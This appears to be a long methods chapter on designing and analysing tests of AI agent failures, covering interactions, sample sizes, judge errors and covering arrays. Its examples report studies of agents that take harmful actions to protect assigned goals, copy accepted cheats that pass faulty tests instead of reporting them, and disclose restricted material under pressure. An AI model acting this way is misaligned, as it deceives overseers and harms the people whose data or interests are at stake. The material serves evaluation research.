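Järviniemi and colleagues ran one exploratory test of interactions, checking whether the effectiveness of the action mattered more when the AI had a goal, when nobody would review its actions, or when it was given particular instructions about how to reason. They found no significant interactions and did not test for others. They expected interactions to be smaller than main effects and harder to estimate, and thought many would average out across models and scenarios.

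The three tests are weak evidence that interactions are absent, because each involved a factor with a small main effect. The goal instruction and the goal conflict would be a more promising pair to test, since a conflict should have less effect on an AI with no assigned goal. Averaging over models can also hide interactions, just as averaging over questions can.

Even a perfect fit would be little evidence of how many conditions a failure needs, because additive effects can produce a high trigger order. Suppose the bank's assistant fails exactly when three conditions are all present. A model without interaction terms can closely match this pattern. If the baseline log-odds are −25 and each condition adds 10, the predicted failure rate is 99.3% with all three conditions and at most 0.7% otherwise.

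The choice of levels also makes main effects look larger relative to interactions on the percentage scale. To observe more failures, Järviniemi and colleagues included a goal in 89% of samples, a goal conflict in 75% and an effective action in 85%. If a failure required all three, main effects would account for 83% of its variance and the three-factor interaction for only 1%. In a balanced experiment, with each factor present in half the samples, the shares would be 43% and 14%.

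Järviniemi and colleagues also measured how well the additive approach predicts behavior. Some uncertainty about an outcome is unavoidable because the models' outputs are random. The rest is explainable, meaning it would disappear if the analyst knew the true failure rate of every configuration. To estimate the explainable part, they ran a random subset of configurations 30 times each for a few pairings of model and scenario. An additive model that included the twelve factors and details specific to each scenario explained roughly half of this part on average. An additive model with only the twelve factors often explained much less.

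The missing half could come from interactions or from details that the statistical model leaves out. In one scenario, the AI reviews transcripts of other AIs' work, and a random seed determines which transcripts it sees. Järviniemi and colleagues think this seed had a large effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but neither of their statistical models included it.

Estimation error is a third possibility. If every configuration had a true failure rate of 10%, 30 runs of each would still produce observed rates from about 0% to 20%, and an analyst could mistake these differences for real ones. The researchers' figure for Sonnet 4.5 exceeded 100%, which is possible only if they underestimated the explainable part.

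Their code and transcripts are public, so others could separate these explanations:

1. Split the repeated runs of each configuration into two halves. If a configuration fails much more often than the additive model predicts in one half but not in the other, the excess is probably noise.
2. Add the seed, the exact goal and the version of each text to the model. Any excess that disappears came from those details.
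3. Add interactions between pairs of factors, and test the predictions on configurations that the fit did not use. An improvement there would be evidence of interactions that carry over to new situations.

The third step can use the main data set even though most of its configurations appear only once, because many configurations share each pair of levels.

### Weighing a goal against a harm

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) tested additivity more directly in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. They combined 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts in which the AI must either cause the harm or lose the goal. The stakes ranged from short delays to 100 deaths. They calculated the log-odds of choosing the harm from the output probabilities of one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

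In separate questions, the model had compared goals with other goals and harms with other harms, which gave each goal an importance score and each harm a severity score. The sum of the two scores explained 55.8% of the variance in conflicts left out of the fit. Including an interaction between the scores raised this only to 59.2%.

The scores miss some of what matters about each goal and harm, so part of the remaining variance is still additive. When Jaipersaud and Creager estimated a separate effect for every goal and every harm, an additive model explained 81.0% of the variance. Adding one interaction pattern raised this to 88.8%, explaining about two fifths of what the additive model had missed. Main effects therefore explain most of the variance, but the interaction is large enough to affect predictions for individual conflicts.

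They also placed 94 of the conflicts in fictional workplace scenarios. The added context shifted answers toward refusal by a similar amount on the log-odds scale for most conflicts, so it interacted little with the strength of the original preference. The harmful-action rate was 47.8% when the model described its next action in a sentence and 73.8% when it had to call a tool.

The rate of harmful actions fell sharply when the model had to work out the situation itself. In a simulated mailbox, it was 45.3% when the prompt stated that the harmful action was the only way to preserve the goal, 25.4% when the model had to infer this, and 2.8% when it also had to find the relevant messages. In the last version, 84% of runs ended with neither the harmful action nor a refusal. Having the facts in view is therefore almost necessary for harm in this setup, but an experiment that always supplies them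 would not count this among the factors that trigger the failure.

### One accepted cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a single change had a much larger effect. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. An agent could pass only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. The instructions prohibited cheating and told agents to report any problem they could not solve as specified.

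Among agents using GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of those working alone cheated. Of those in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated if the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% if it contained only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 attempts when it could see an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test every time.

An accepted cheat looks like one factor, but it has several parts. Agents see code that passes, a label that marks it as accepted, and a sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. Vaid removed the label and the sentence separately, and a different experiment left out both:

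| Shown with the cheat | Agents that cheated, out of 84 |
|---|---|
| Neither label nor sentence | 54 (64%) |
| Label only | 68 (81%) |
| Sentence only | 74 (88%) |
| Label and sentence | 81 (96%) |

Adding the separate effects in percentage points gives an impossible rate of 105%, while adding them on the log-odds scale gives 95%, almost exactly the observed rate. The comparison is approximate because the first row comes from another experiment, but it shows no sign that the label and the sentence interact on the log-odds scale.

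The trigger order depends on the tolerance. If a cheating rate above 50% counts as a failure, seeing the cheat is enough in all four rows. If the tolerance is 90%, failure requires the cheat, the label and the sentence. The sentence also had an effect when there was no cheat to copy. Among agents shown an empty record, 30 of 68 single agents who saw the sentence cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who did not see it.

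The exact text also mattered. In one comparison, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat that another agent had written, but only 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenters. A tester who treated "accepted cheat" as a single level and used only the experimenters' text would have greatly underestimated the risk.

Another experiment crossed acceptance with a warning from an honest agent. After the warning, 82% of agents still cheated if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label. The warning reduced cheating by at most 18 points after acceptance, since the rate without it cannot exceed 100%. In two other experiments with unlabeled cheats, a warning reduced cheating by 43 and 61 points, so the two factors interact strongly in percentage points. Vaid's odds ratios also suggest an interaction, as the warning cut the odds of cheating by a factor of about 7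 after acceptance and 25 overall. But the raw counts from one of the experiments with unlabeled cheats also give a factor of about 7, so the interaction is less certain on the log-odds scale.

None of these orders count the faulty test as a factor. Without it, an honest solution would pass and an agent would have no reason to cheat, so counting it would raise each trigger order above by one.

### Pressure from supervisors, peers and memory

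In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) found interactions that no change of measurement scale can remove. They tested six models on 210 workplace tasks and varied whether the supervisor's messages, other agents' messages and the agent's long-term memory were each positive, neutral or negative. A negative supervisor, for example, pressed the agent to act before getting approval or to disclose restricted material.

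They ran 16 of the 27 possible combinations, including all eight that use only neutral and negative levels. These eight form a full factorial experiment, so it is possible to calculate every interaction from the published rates. For unauthorized disclosure, averaged over the six models, the results are:

| Negative conditions | Disclosure rate | Sum of separate effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | – |
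| Supervisor | 51.7% | – |
| Peers | 23.4% | – |
| Memory | 40.9% | – |
| Supervisor and peers | 63.6% | 58.6% |
| Supervisor and memory | 58.9% | 76.1% |
| Peers and memory | 60.2% | 47.8% |
| All three | 52.3% | 83.0% |

Main effects account for 67% of the variance between these eight rates, two-factor interactions for 27% and the three-factor interaction for 6%. That 6% understates the error from leaving out the three-factor interaction in the case that looks worst, where all three conditions are negative. A model with the main effects and all the two-factor interactions, measured from the neutral baseline, predicts a rate of 83% for this case, which is about 31 points too high. An additive model on the log-odds scale predicts 85%.

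The disclosure rate falls when the third negative condition is added, whereas a ceiling would only explain why it stops rising. Making any one of the three conditions negative increases disclosure when the other two are neutral and reduces it when the other two are negative. This crossover interaction remains on any monotone scale. The falls are unlikely to be due to chance. When Luo and colleagues compared the same models on the same tasks, adding the third negative condition reduced disclosure by 7 to 11 points, and all three differences were significant after correction. The average fell in five of the six models.

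They suggest that further pressure adds little once negative messages dominate, and may introduce redundancy or conflict. Alternatively, the request may look suspicious when three sources urge the same violation. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The fall also changes the trigger order. If the bank's limit were 55%, a negative supervisor and negative peers would push the rate above it with neutral memory, but not with negative memory. The full trigger therefore combines three levels, which are a negative supervisor, negative peers and neutral memory. A pairwise array might miss this combination, as with the hidden fault in NIST's five-input program.

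The effect of protective messages also reversed depending on the agent's memory. With neutral memory, positive peers reduced disclosure from 16.5% to 2.4%. With negative memory, the rate was 40.9% with neutral peers and 59.6% with positive ones. Missing runs may explain some of this difference, since comparisons involving these mixed conditions cover fewer than 800 model-task pairs, while most of the simpler ones cover more than 1,000. But Luo and colleagues also compared matching runs and found that a positive supervisor and positive peers together increased disclosure by 9.5 percentage points in agents with negative memory. A bank that tested protective messages only under neutral conditions would expect them to help.

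### Scenarios tuned until they fail

Researchers often have to adjust an agent scenario many times before they see any unsafe behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw none in their first versions, and in some cases tried around a dozen changes or rewrote large parts of a scenario. This tuning is a reasonable way to show that a failure is possible, but it can distort the estimated interaction order.

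Suppose the bank's assistant discloses account details only when four conditions hold: the conversation is long, retrieved documents are present, the request is urgent and the user claims to be an employee. The first tests find no failures, so the bank lengthens every conversation and adds documents to every test. Now the assistant fails when users who claim to be employees make urgent requests. If the bank varies only urgency and profession from then on, it will measure a trigger order of two instead of four, because the other two necessary conditions are present in every test. In general, the measured order is too low by the number of trigger levels that never change.

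Published scenarios contain many such fixed features. Luo and colleagues' example of a completely neutral configuration still includes an outsider who asks for confidential files and someone who pretends to own the files. The 16.5% disclosure rate without negative conditions is therefore not the rate to expect in ordinary work. In Järviniemi and colleagues' scenarios, minor changes of phrasing had almost no effect, but details such as how theatrical a security alert sounded had large effects.

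Some research teams automate the tuning. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one model score each draft dilemma and another rewrite it until the conflict was sharp enough. They then chose a high-pressure baseline, in which agents took the harmful action 70.3% of the time, and changed one factor at a time. Leaving the goal implicit lowered the rate to 44.2%, and telling the agent that it was responsible for the outcome lowered it to 57.6%. Because both effects were measured from that baseline, they do not show whether the effects would add if both changes were made together, or whether either change would matter in a less pressured situation.

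Tuning can also make the order look too high. Suppose the bank writes 20 versions of a scenario and keeps the one that fails most often when a request is both urgent and in JSON. That version fails 30% of the time with both conditions and 12% in the other three configurations. Because the bank chose the version for its high failure rate with both conditions, it would be misled into concluding that the failure needs urgency and JSON together. The two conditions might have no effect in the other 19 versions. Järviniemi and colleagues describe the same problem for a single factor. If researchers tune a scenario while it contains a threat to the AI, removing the threat will probably lower the failure rate even if the threat was not the cause.

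To reduce this bias, they judged each change to a scenario by its effect on randomly drawn configurations and models, instead of on the configuration they expected to fail. This protects comparisons between the twelve factors fairly well, but less well for levels they rarely sampled. It does not show what would happen in a scenario that nobody had tuned.

The bank can also treat its own adjustments as factors in the design. Once it has a failing scenario, it can restore the shorter conversation in some tests and remove the documents in some. It can then repeat the most important configurations in new scenarios written before anyone has seen the results. If it lacks the resources for this, it should describe the trigger order as the number of additional conditions needed within that scenario, and list what the scenario always contains.

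## Sample sizes for rare and random failures

All these comparisons depend on how accurately the bank can measure failure rates. When outputs are random and failures are rare, accurate estimates take many runs, and estimating interactions usually takes more runs than estimating main effects.

### How the standard error grows with order

Suppose the bank divides N runs equally among all the combinations of k two-level factors. Each of the 2ᵏ combinations is a cell containing N/2ᵏ runs. If a single outcome has standard deviation σ, the observed failure rate in a cell has variance σ²/(N/2ᵏ), or 2ᵏσ²/N.

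With one factor, the effect is the difference between two cells. With two factors, the interaction is a difference between differences, like the 22-point excess for JSON with urgency. With three, it is the change in that excess when the language changes. A k-fold difference of this kind adds or subtracts the rates of all 2ᵏ cells, so its variance is 2ᵏ × 2ᵏσ²/N, and its standard error is

2ᵏσ/√N.

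Each extra factor in an interaction doubles the standard error of its estimate, and halving that error takes four times as many runs. An interaction of order k therefore needs 4ᵏ⁻¹ times as many runs as a main effect of the same size. Yates's halving does not change the number of runs needed, because it gives every effect the same standard error, 2σ/√N, but also divides the interaction by 2ᵏ⁻¹.

Smaller interactions need even more runs. Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, assumes that a two-factor interaction is half as large as the main effect. The interaction's larger standard error multiplies the required sample by four, and the smaller effect multiplies it by four again. Under this assumption, a study with an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant main effect (80% power) has only a 10% chance of finding a significant interaction.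 Interaction estimates that reach significance are on average more than three times too large.

The factor of 16 depends on the pattern of effects. Gelman's 2023 post of the same name compares three cases in which a treatment has an average effect of 20:

| Effect in group A | Effect in group B | Runs for the interaction, relative to the main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 4 times |
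| 0 | 40 | the same |

A failure that needs several conditions at once resembles the last row. With Yates's halving, its main effects and interactions are all the same size, so the interactions are no harder to detect than the main effects. But high-order interactions are often smaller than main effects, so this may not hold for the bank.

### A failure rate near 1%

For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the true effect must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Solving for N gives

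N = 7.85 × 4ᵏσ²/δ²,

where δ is the size of the effect. At a failure rate of 1%, σ² is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. If δ is 2 percentage points, the bank needs:

| Effect | Runs |
|---|---|
| Main effect | 780 |
| Two-way difference | 3,100 |
| Three-way difference | 12,400 |
| Four-way difference | 49,700 |

A three-way difference of 2 percentage points can come from small differences in failure rate between cells. If there are no other effects, four of the eight cells fail 1.25% of the time and the other four fail 0.75% of the time.

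The formula assumes independent runs, equal variance in every cell and roughly normal estimates. These assumptions can be far off for rare failures, but the first row is still close to correct. A 2-point main effect around an average of 1% means failure rates of 0% and 2%. With 390 runs at each level, the bank expects about eight failures at one level and none at the other. An exact test needs at least six failures against none for significance, which has a 79% chance of happening. The required sample size depends more on what "near 1%" means. If the rates are 1% and 3%, the average variance is twice as large and the bank needs about 1,500 runs in total.

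### Seeing a failure once

Exposing a failure takes fewer runs than estimating an effect of similar size. If the assistant fails 1% of the time in the trigger cell, the probability that n runs there all pass is 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299, which gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A balanced experiment on three two-level factors puts an eighth of its runs in that cell, so it needs about 2,400 runs in total.

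One failure says little about the rate. A single failure in 299 runs is compatible with any rate from about 0.01% to 1.9%.

The usual confidence interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. If all the runs pass, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width and wrongly suggests certainty, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval, and consider the exact Clopper-Pearson interval valid but too wide. For no failures in 100 runs, all three have an upper limit between 3.5% and 4%.

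In one set of simulations with 100 test questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time. But those simulations drew the true success rate evenly from 0% to 100%, and coverage is much lower for rare failures. With a true failure rate of 1% and 100 runs, the interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time, mainly because 37% of such experiments have no failures.

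### One run in each cell

With only one run per cell, the bank cannot separate the highest-order interaction from noise because, as in Sengupta's experiment with one seed, it has no data left to estimate the noise. Suppose it runs each of the eight configurations of language, format and pressure once, and only the urgent JSON request in Portuguese fails. An assistant that always fails in that cell and never elsewhere would produce this result every time. An assistant that fails 12.5% of the time in every cell would produce exactly one failure 39% of the time.

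Repeating the failing configuration would help. The first assistant would certainly fail again, while the second would fail again only one time in eight.

Larger experiments have the same limitation. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026), language models rated lesson transcripts, and the analysis crossed transcripts, rating criteria, models and prompts. With one score per combination, an analyst can't separate the four-way interaction from residual noise but can still estimate lower-order effects.

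### Empty cells in logistic regression

A cell with no failures has undefined log-odds. In logistic regression, this can cause separation, where some combination of factors perfectly predicts the outcome in the data. The best-fitting coefficients are then infinite. Software may report a huge coefficient with a huge standard error, or stop at an arbitrary value.

Suppose the bank runs four cells 100 times each and sees 20 failures with JSON and urgency together, and none in the other three cells. Firth's penalized logistic regression is a standard way to keep the estimates finite. When the model includes every interaction, this method amounts to adding half a failure and half a success to each cell. The estimated interaction is 3.9 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of about 2.5. The approximate 95% interval runs from −0.9 to 8.8, which includes zero.

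The excess is about 20 percentage points, which is clearly positive. On the log-odds scale, its sign is uncertain because of the floor effect described earlier, and penalization does not add the information needed to determine it.

Bayesian regression instead uses a prior distribution that makes very large coefficients unlikely. A multilevel version shrinks the estimates for rare configurations, as MAIHDA does for small groups. When several cells are empty, the prior can largely determine the answer, so the bank should check whether its conclusion holds under both a wider and a narrower prior. *Don’t Pass@𝑘* applies the Bayesian approach to outcomes with more than two categories, which would let the bank distinguish partial from full disclosure.

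### Repeats are not new evidence about wording

The formulas above also assume that every run is independent, which is false if the bank sends the same text many times. Suppose one wording in ten fails 10% of the time and the others never fail, so the average failure rate is 1%. The bank has 1,000 runs:

| Plan | Standard error of the failure rate | Chance of no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 wordings, one run each | 0.3 points | under 0.01% |
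| 10 wordings, 100 runs each | 1.0 point | 35% |

The second plan is only as precise as 100 independent runs. It is most likely to go badly wrong if none of the ten wordings is a bad one, and repeating the same wordings more times cannot fix that.

An analyst who treats the 1,000 repeated runs as independent would report a standard error about a third of the correct size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a similar error in real data from a reading test with several questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within each group of related questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) instead resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases, rather than individual paraphrases, for the same purpose.

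For the bank, the groups are usually the underlying requests. If it sends the same requests in every configuration, the variance of an estimated effect comes from differences in the effect between requests and from randomness in the outputs. In an example from Miller, two models answer the same 198 questions. Raising the number of answers per question from one to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. By the same formula, using the same number of runs on ten times as many questions, with one answer each, would lower it to 4.2 points.

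Repeats are more valuable when new questions are scarce. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that random outputs typically added more noise than the choice of questions. Averaging several answers to each question therefore made the comparisons much more sensitive, but it only removes noise from random outputs. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Enough repeats can make the estimate for the fixed set as precise as needed, but an equally precise estimate for the wider population may also require more questions.

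### Configurations, wordings or repeats

If every run takes the same resources, the bank should usually use a new request or wording for each run and spread the runs over many configurations. In a balanced design, testing a new configuration contributes as much to each estimated effect as repeating an old one, and it also reduces aliasing.

New wordings can cost more because someone has to write and check them. If s² is the average variance from random outputs within a wording and τ² is the variance between wordings, the best number of repeats per wording is

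√(s²/τ² × cost of a new wording/cost of a run).

In the example above, s² is ten times τ². If a new wording costs as much as ten runs, the bank should run each wording ten times. To estimate s² and τ², it needs a pilot with at least two runs of some wordings.

Studies appear to disagree about how much prompt wording matters. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used a pilot to estimate how much each source contributed to the error in several evaluations. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the choice of questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the estimated average, and prompt wording for under 3%. Running each question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as that from a plan that added questions first and then wordings.

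Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found a far larger effect of wording in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They estimated how often small open models give harmful answers to dangerous requests, then had another model paraphrase each request 25 times. Many paraphrases changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the worst of the 25 paraphrases raised it from about one in a million to 19% for Microsoft's Phi-4. The two findings are compatible, because an average over many questions can hide large changes in particular ones.

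Finding rare failures on a particular text still requires repeated runs. When Angell and colleagues took the most predictable answer from Llama-3.1-8B, it was harmful for 1.6% of 313 requests. When they sampled 10,000 random answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. It would be sensible for the bank to test broadly first, then repeat the configurations and wordings that failed or would do the most damage if they failed.

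### Errors by the judge

Testers often use another language model as a judge to decide which answers count as failures. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes the judge's errors with two numbers. The true positive rate is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and the false positive rate is the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. The flagged rate is then

false positive rate + (true positive rate − false positive rate) × true failure rate.

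Suppose the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good answers. At a true failure rate of 1%, it flags 2.9% of answers, and most of those flags are wrong. If its error rates are the same in every cell, all measured effects in percentage points shrink to 88% of their true size. Because the effects are smaller and the false flags add noise, detecting the same true effect takes about 3.6 times as many runs as it would with a perfect judge.

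A judge's errors can create an interaction on the log-odds scale even when its error rates are the same in every condition. In an earlier example, the failure rate was 1% with neither typos nor hostility, 5% with either one alone and 21.5% with both, so there was no interaction in log-odds. With this judge, the measured rates would be 2.9%, 6.4% and 20.9%, and the measured odds of failure with both would be about 1.7 times the odds predicted from the separate effects.

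Errors that differ between cells are worse, because they can create or hide an interaction on any scale. If the judge wrongly flags 10% of terse JSON answers to urgent requests as disclosures, but only 2% of other answers, the bank will measure an interaction of about 8 points that does not exist. A judge that misses disclosures inside JSON could hide a real interaction.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that disagreement between judges leaves an error that adding test items cannot reduce. In Messing's analysis of 141 answers from a safety benchmark, differences between three judges accounted for 44% of the variance in the average safety rating, and disagreements about particular answers for another 17%. Using three judges and three wordings of their instructions, which takes nine judgments per answer instead of one, cut the standard error by 49%. Going up to five wordings and eight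 repeats, which takes 120 judgments per answer, cut it by only another 5%.

The bank needs human labels to correct mistakes that the judges share, because averaging over judges does not remove them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses answers labeled by both people and the judge to estimate the judge's error rates and correct the result. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) likewise combines a small human-labeled set with a much larger set labeled only by the judge. To study interactions, the bank has to estimate the error rates in each important cell, because one overall correction would leave the 8-point false interaction in place.

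The correction is imprecise for rare failures. If people check 500 good answers and find that the judge flags 2% of them, the uncertainty in that 2% alone makes the corrected failure rate uncertain by about 1.4 percentage points in either direction, which is more than the 1% rate the bank is trying to measure. It would be better for people to read every flagged answer, about 29 per 1,000 runs here, and a random sample of the rest to look for missed failures.

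### Searching through many effects

The bank's twelve factors have 298 effects up to order three. If none of them were real, testing each at the 5% level would still produce about 15 significant results on average. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. An estimated effect then has to be 3.76 standard errors from zero to be significant, instead of 1.96, and the number of runs needed for 80% power rises 2.7-fold. For the three-way difference of 2 points, that means about 33,600 runs instead of 12,400.

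Methods that control the false discovery rate (the expected share of false findings among the effects reported) are less strict, so they suit a first search. The bank can then test the most promising candidates on new runs. With ten candidates, the Bonferroni threshold falls to 2.81 standard errors. The new runs also correct the exaggeration that comes from picking the largest estimates.

Researchers should list the interactions they expect before looking at the results. Gelman warns that researchers who don't find the main effect they were looking for can fall back on interactions, since there are so many to try. They can also choose the scale, failure threshold and judge, which multiplies the number of analyses available.

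### Rates too low to sample directly

Direct sampling becomes impractical for very rare failures. The relative standard error of an estimated failure rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures seen, so reducing it to 20% takes about 25 failures. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, seeing that many takes about 250,000 runs in a single configuration.

Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed with importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity so that it produces harmful answers more often, then sample from the altered model and weight each answer. The weight is the answer's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If each harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. Fifty harmful answers in 500 samples would then give an estimated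 failure rate of 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. In their tests, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, and it can miss kinds of failure that the altered model rarely produces.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the rate of a rare failure in stages. It estimates the chance that an answer passes a moderate level of severity, then the chance that it passes a higher level given that it passed the first, and multiplies the results. For example, three stages with a probability of 1 in 10 each give a rate of 1 in 1,000. The method needs only the model's answers, and it worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 runs. But the failures were excessively long or repetitive answers, which are easy to grade by degree. The prompts also came from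 an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues say the results do not estimate rates in real use. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) instead uses signals from inside the model to shift the sampling toward partly written answers that seem likely to end in a failure.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that searching for rare inputs by importance sampling often finds no trigger, which makes the estimated probability exactly zero. The bank should not treat such a zero as evidence of safety.

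A company may also want to predict how a system will behave when far more people use it than tested it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, first estimate the probability p that each test request produces the bad behavior. They then plot the ten highest values of −log(−log p) against the logarithm of the fraction of requests with values at least that high, fit a straight line, and extend it to rarer requests. For example, if one request in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1%, the line predicts 4.6% for one in 10,000 and 13% for one in 100,000.

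Of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The forecasts depend heavily on the few worst requests in the test set, and they assume that later requests come from the same distribution. The bank can therefore use them to estimate the risk from more of the same traffic, but not from a combination of conditions that its tests left out.

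### What a null result rules out

"No significant interaction" can describe very different evidence. Suppose the bank estimates a three-way difference of 0.3 points at an average failure rate of 1%:

| Runs | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 780 | 2.9 points | −5.3 to 5.9 points |
| 12,400 | 0.7 points | −1.1 to 1.7 points |

Neither result is significant. The larger experiment rules out an excess of 2 points, but the smaller one does not rule out an excess almost six times the average failure rate. A report of a null result should therefore include the confidence interval.

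To claim that an interaction is negligible, the bank has to decide beforehand how large an interaction must be to matter. *A Calibrated Instrument* sets these limits, called equivalence bounds, in advance. With bounds of 2 points in either direction, the larger experiment supports the claim and the smaller one does not. The claim applies only to the average over the requests and wordings tested, on the scale used.

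The bank also needs a confidence interval for a combination's own cell to decide whether that combination stays within its limit. In the larger experiment, each of the eight cells has 1,550 runs. If the assistant fails 16 times in the cell with Portuguese, JSON and urgency, the 95% interval for its failure rate is about 0.6% to 1.7%. If it never fails there, the bank can rule out a rate above about 0.2% with 95% confidence.

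## Choosing how many factors to cover together and how many tests to run

Measuring this precisely is practical only for a few factors. With all twelve, it would take more than six million runs, 1,550 in each of the 4,096 configurations. A covering array includes every combination of settings for any t factors in far fewer configurations, so the bank has to choose the strength t and how many times to run each configuration.

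### How array size grows

Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, list the smallest known arrays for two-level factors. For twelve factors, the sizes are:

| Strength | Combinations to cover | Tests in smallest known array | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 264 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 1,760 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | 7,920 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 25,344 | 64 | at least 54 |
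| 6 | 59,136 | 128 | at least 108 |

The last two minimums follow from *New Covering Array Numbers* (Izquierdo-Marquez and Torres-Jimenez, 2017), which proves that nine factors need 54 tests at strength five. Twelve factors cannot need fewer tests than nine, so they need at least 54. Adding one factor and raising the strength by one at least doubles the minimum, so ten factors need at least 108 tests at strength six, and so do twelve.

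Array size grows slowly with the number of factors. At strength two, 7 tests are enough for 15 two-level factors, 10 tests for 126 and 14 tests for 1,716. Array size grows much faster with the number of levels. With v levels per factor, an array of strength t needs at least vᵗ tests, because any t factors have that many combinations. With four levels, that is at least 64 tests at strength three and 4,096 at strength six. If factors have different numbers of levels, the array needs at least as many tests as the product of the t largest numbers, according to a survey by the mathematician Charles Colbourn. If the bank tested ten languages instead of two, a strength-three array would need at least 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 tests.

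A counting argument explains both patterns. A random test contains a particular combination of t levels with probability 1/vᵗ, so n random tests all miss it with probability (1 − 1/vᵗ)ⁿ. With k factors, there are C(k, t) × vᵗ combinations. Multiplying these two numbers gives the expected number of missed combinations. If it is below 1, some set of n tests must miss none. This happens when n is about

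vᵗ × ln(C(k, t) × vᵗ).

For a fixed strength and number of levels, the logarithm grows in proportion to log k, so array size grows roughly as vᵗ log k. The formula gives about 60 tests for the bank's triples, but the best array needs only 15.

Here is a seven-test array of strength two for the bank. The columns follow the order of the bank's original list of factors, with 0 for the first level and 1 for the second:

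| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
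| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

It uses a standard construction that Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*. The first test sets every factor to 1. Each factor is also set to 1 in two other tests, and no two factors have the same pair of tests. Any two factors therefore take all four combinations of values (00, 01, 10 and 11) across the tests.

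The array also shows that strength two is a weak guarantee. JSON (column 4) and urgency (column 5) occur together only in test 1, where every other factor is also at its second level, including the notice that staff monitor the chat. If the notice makes the assistant more careful, the bank will miss a failure that JSON and urgency cause in unmonitored chats. For 30 of the 66 pairs of factors, test 1 is the only test with both at their second level.

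The 24-test array of strength four is better for most purposes, since it has only nine more tests than the smallest array of strength three. Choi, Kim and Oh proved in *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays* (2011) that it is unique, apart from reordering the tests or factors and swapping levels. It contains each pair of levels six times, each triple three times, and each combination of four levels once or twice. It also contains 69% of the combinations of five levels and 37% of those of six.

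Proving that an array is as small as possible can take a very long time. *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (Hiess and Kampel, 2025) reports almost 512 days of computing to show that 17 tests cannot cover every triple of 17 two-level factors. Eighteen tests are enough for up to 20 such factors.

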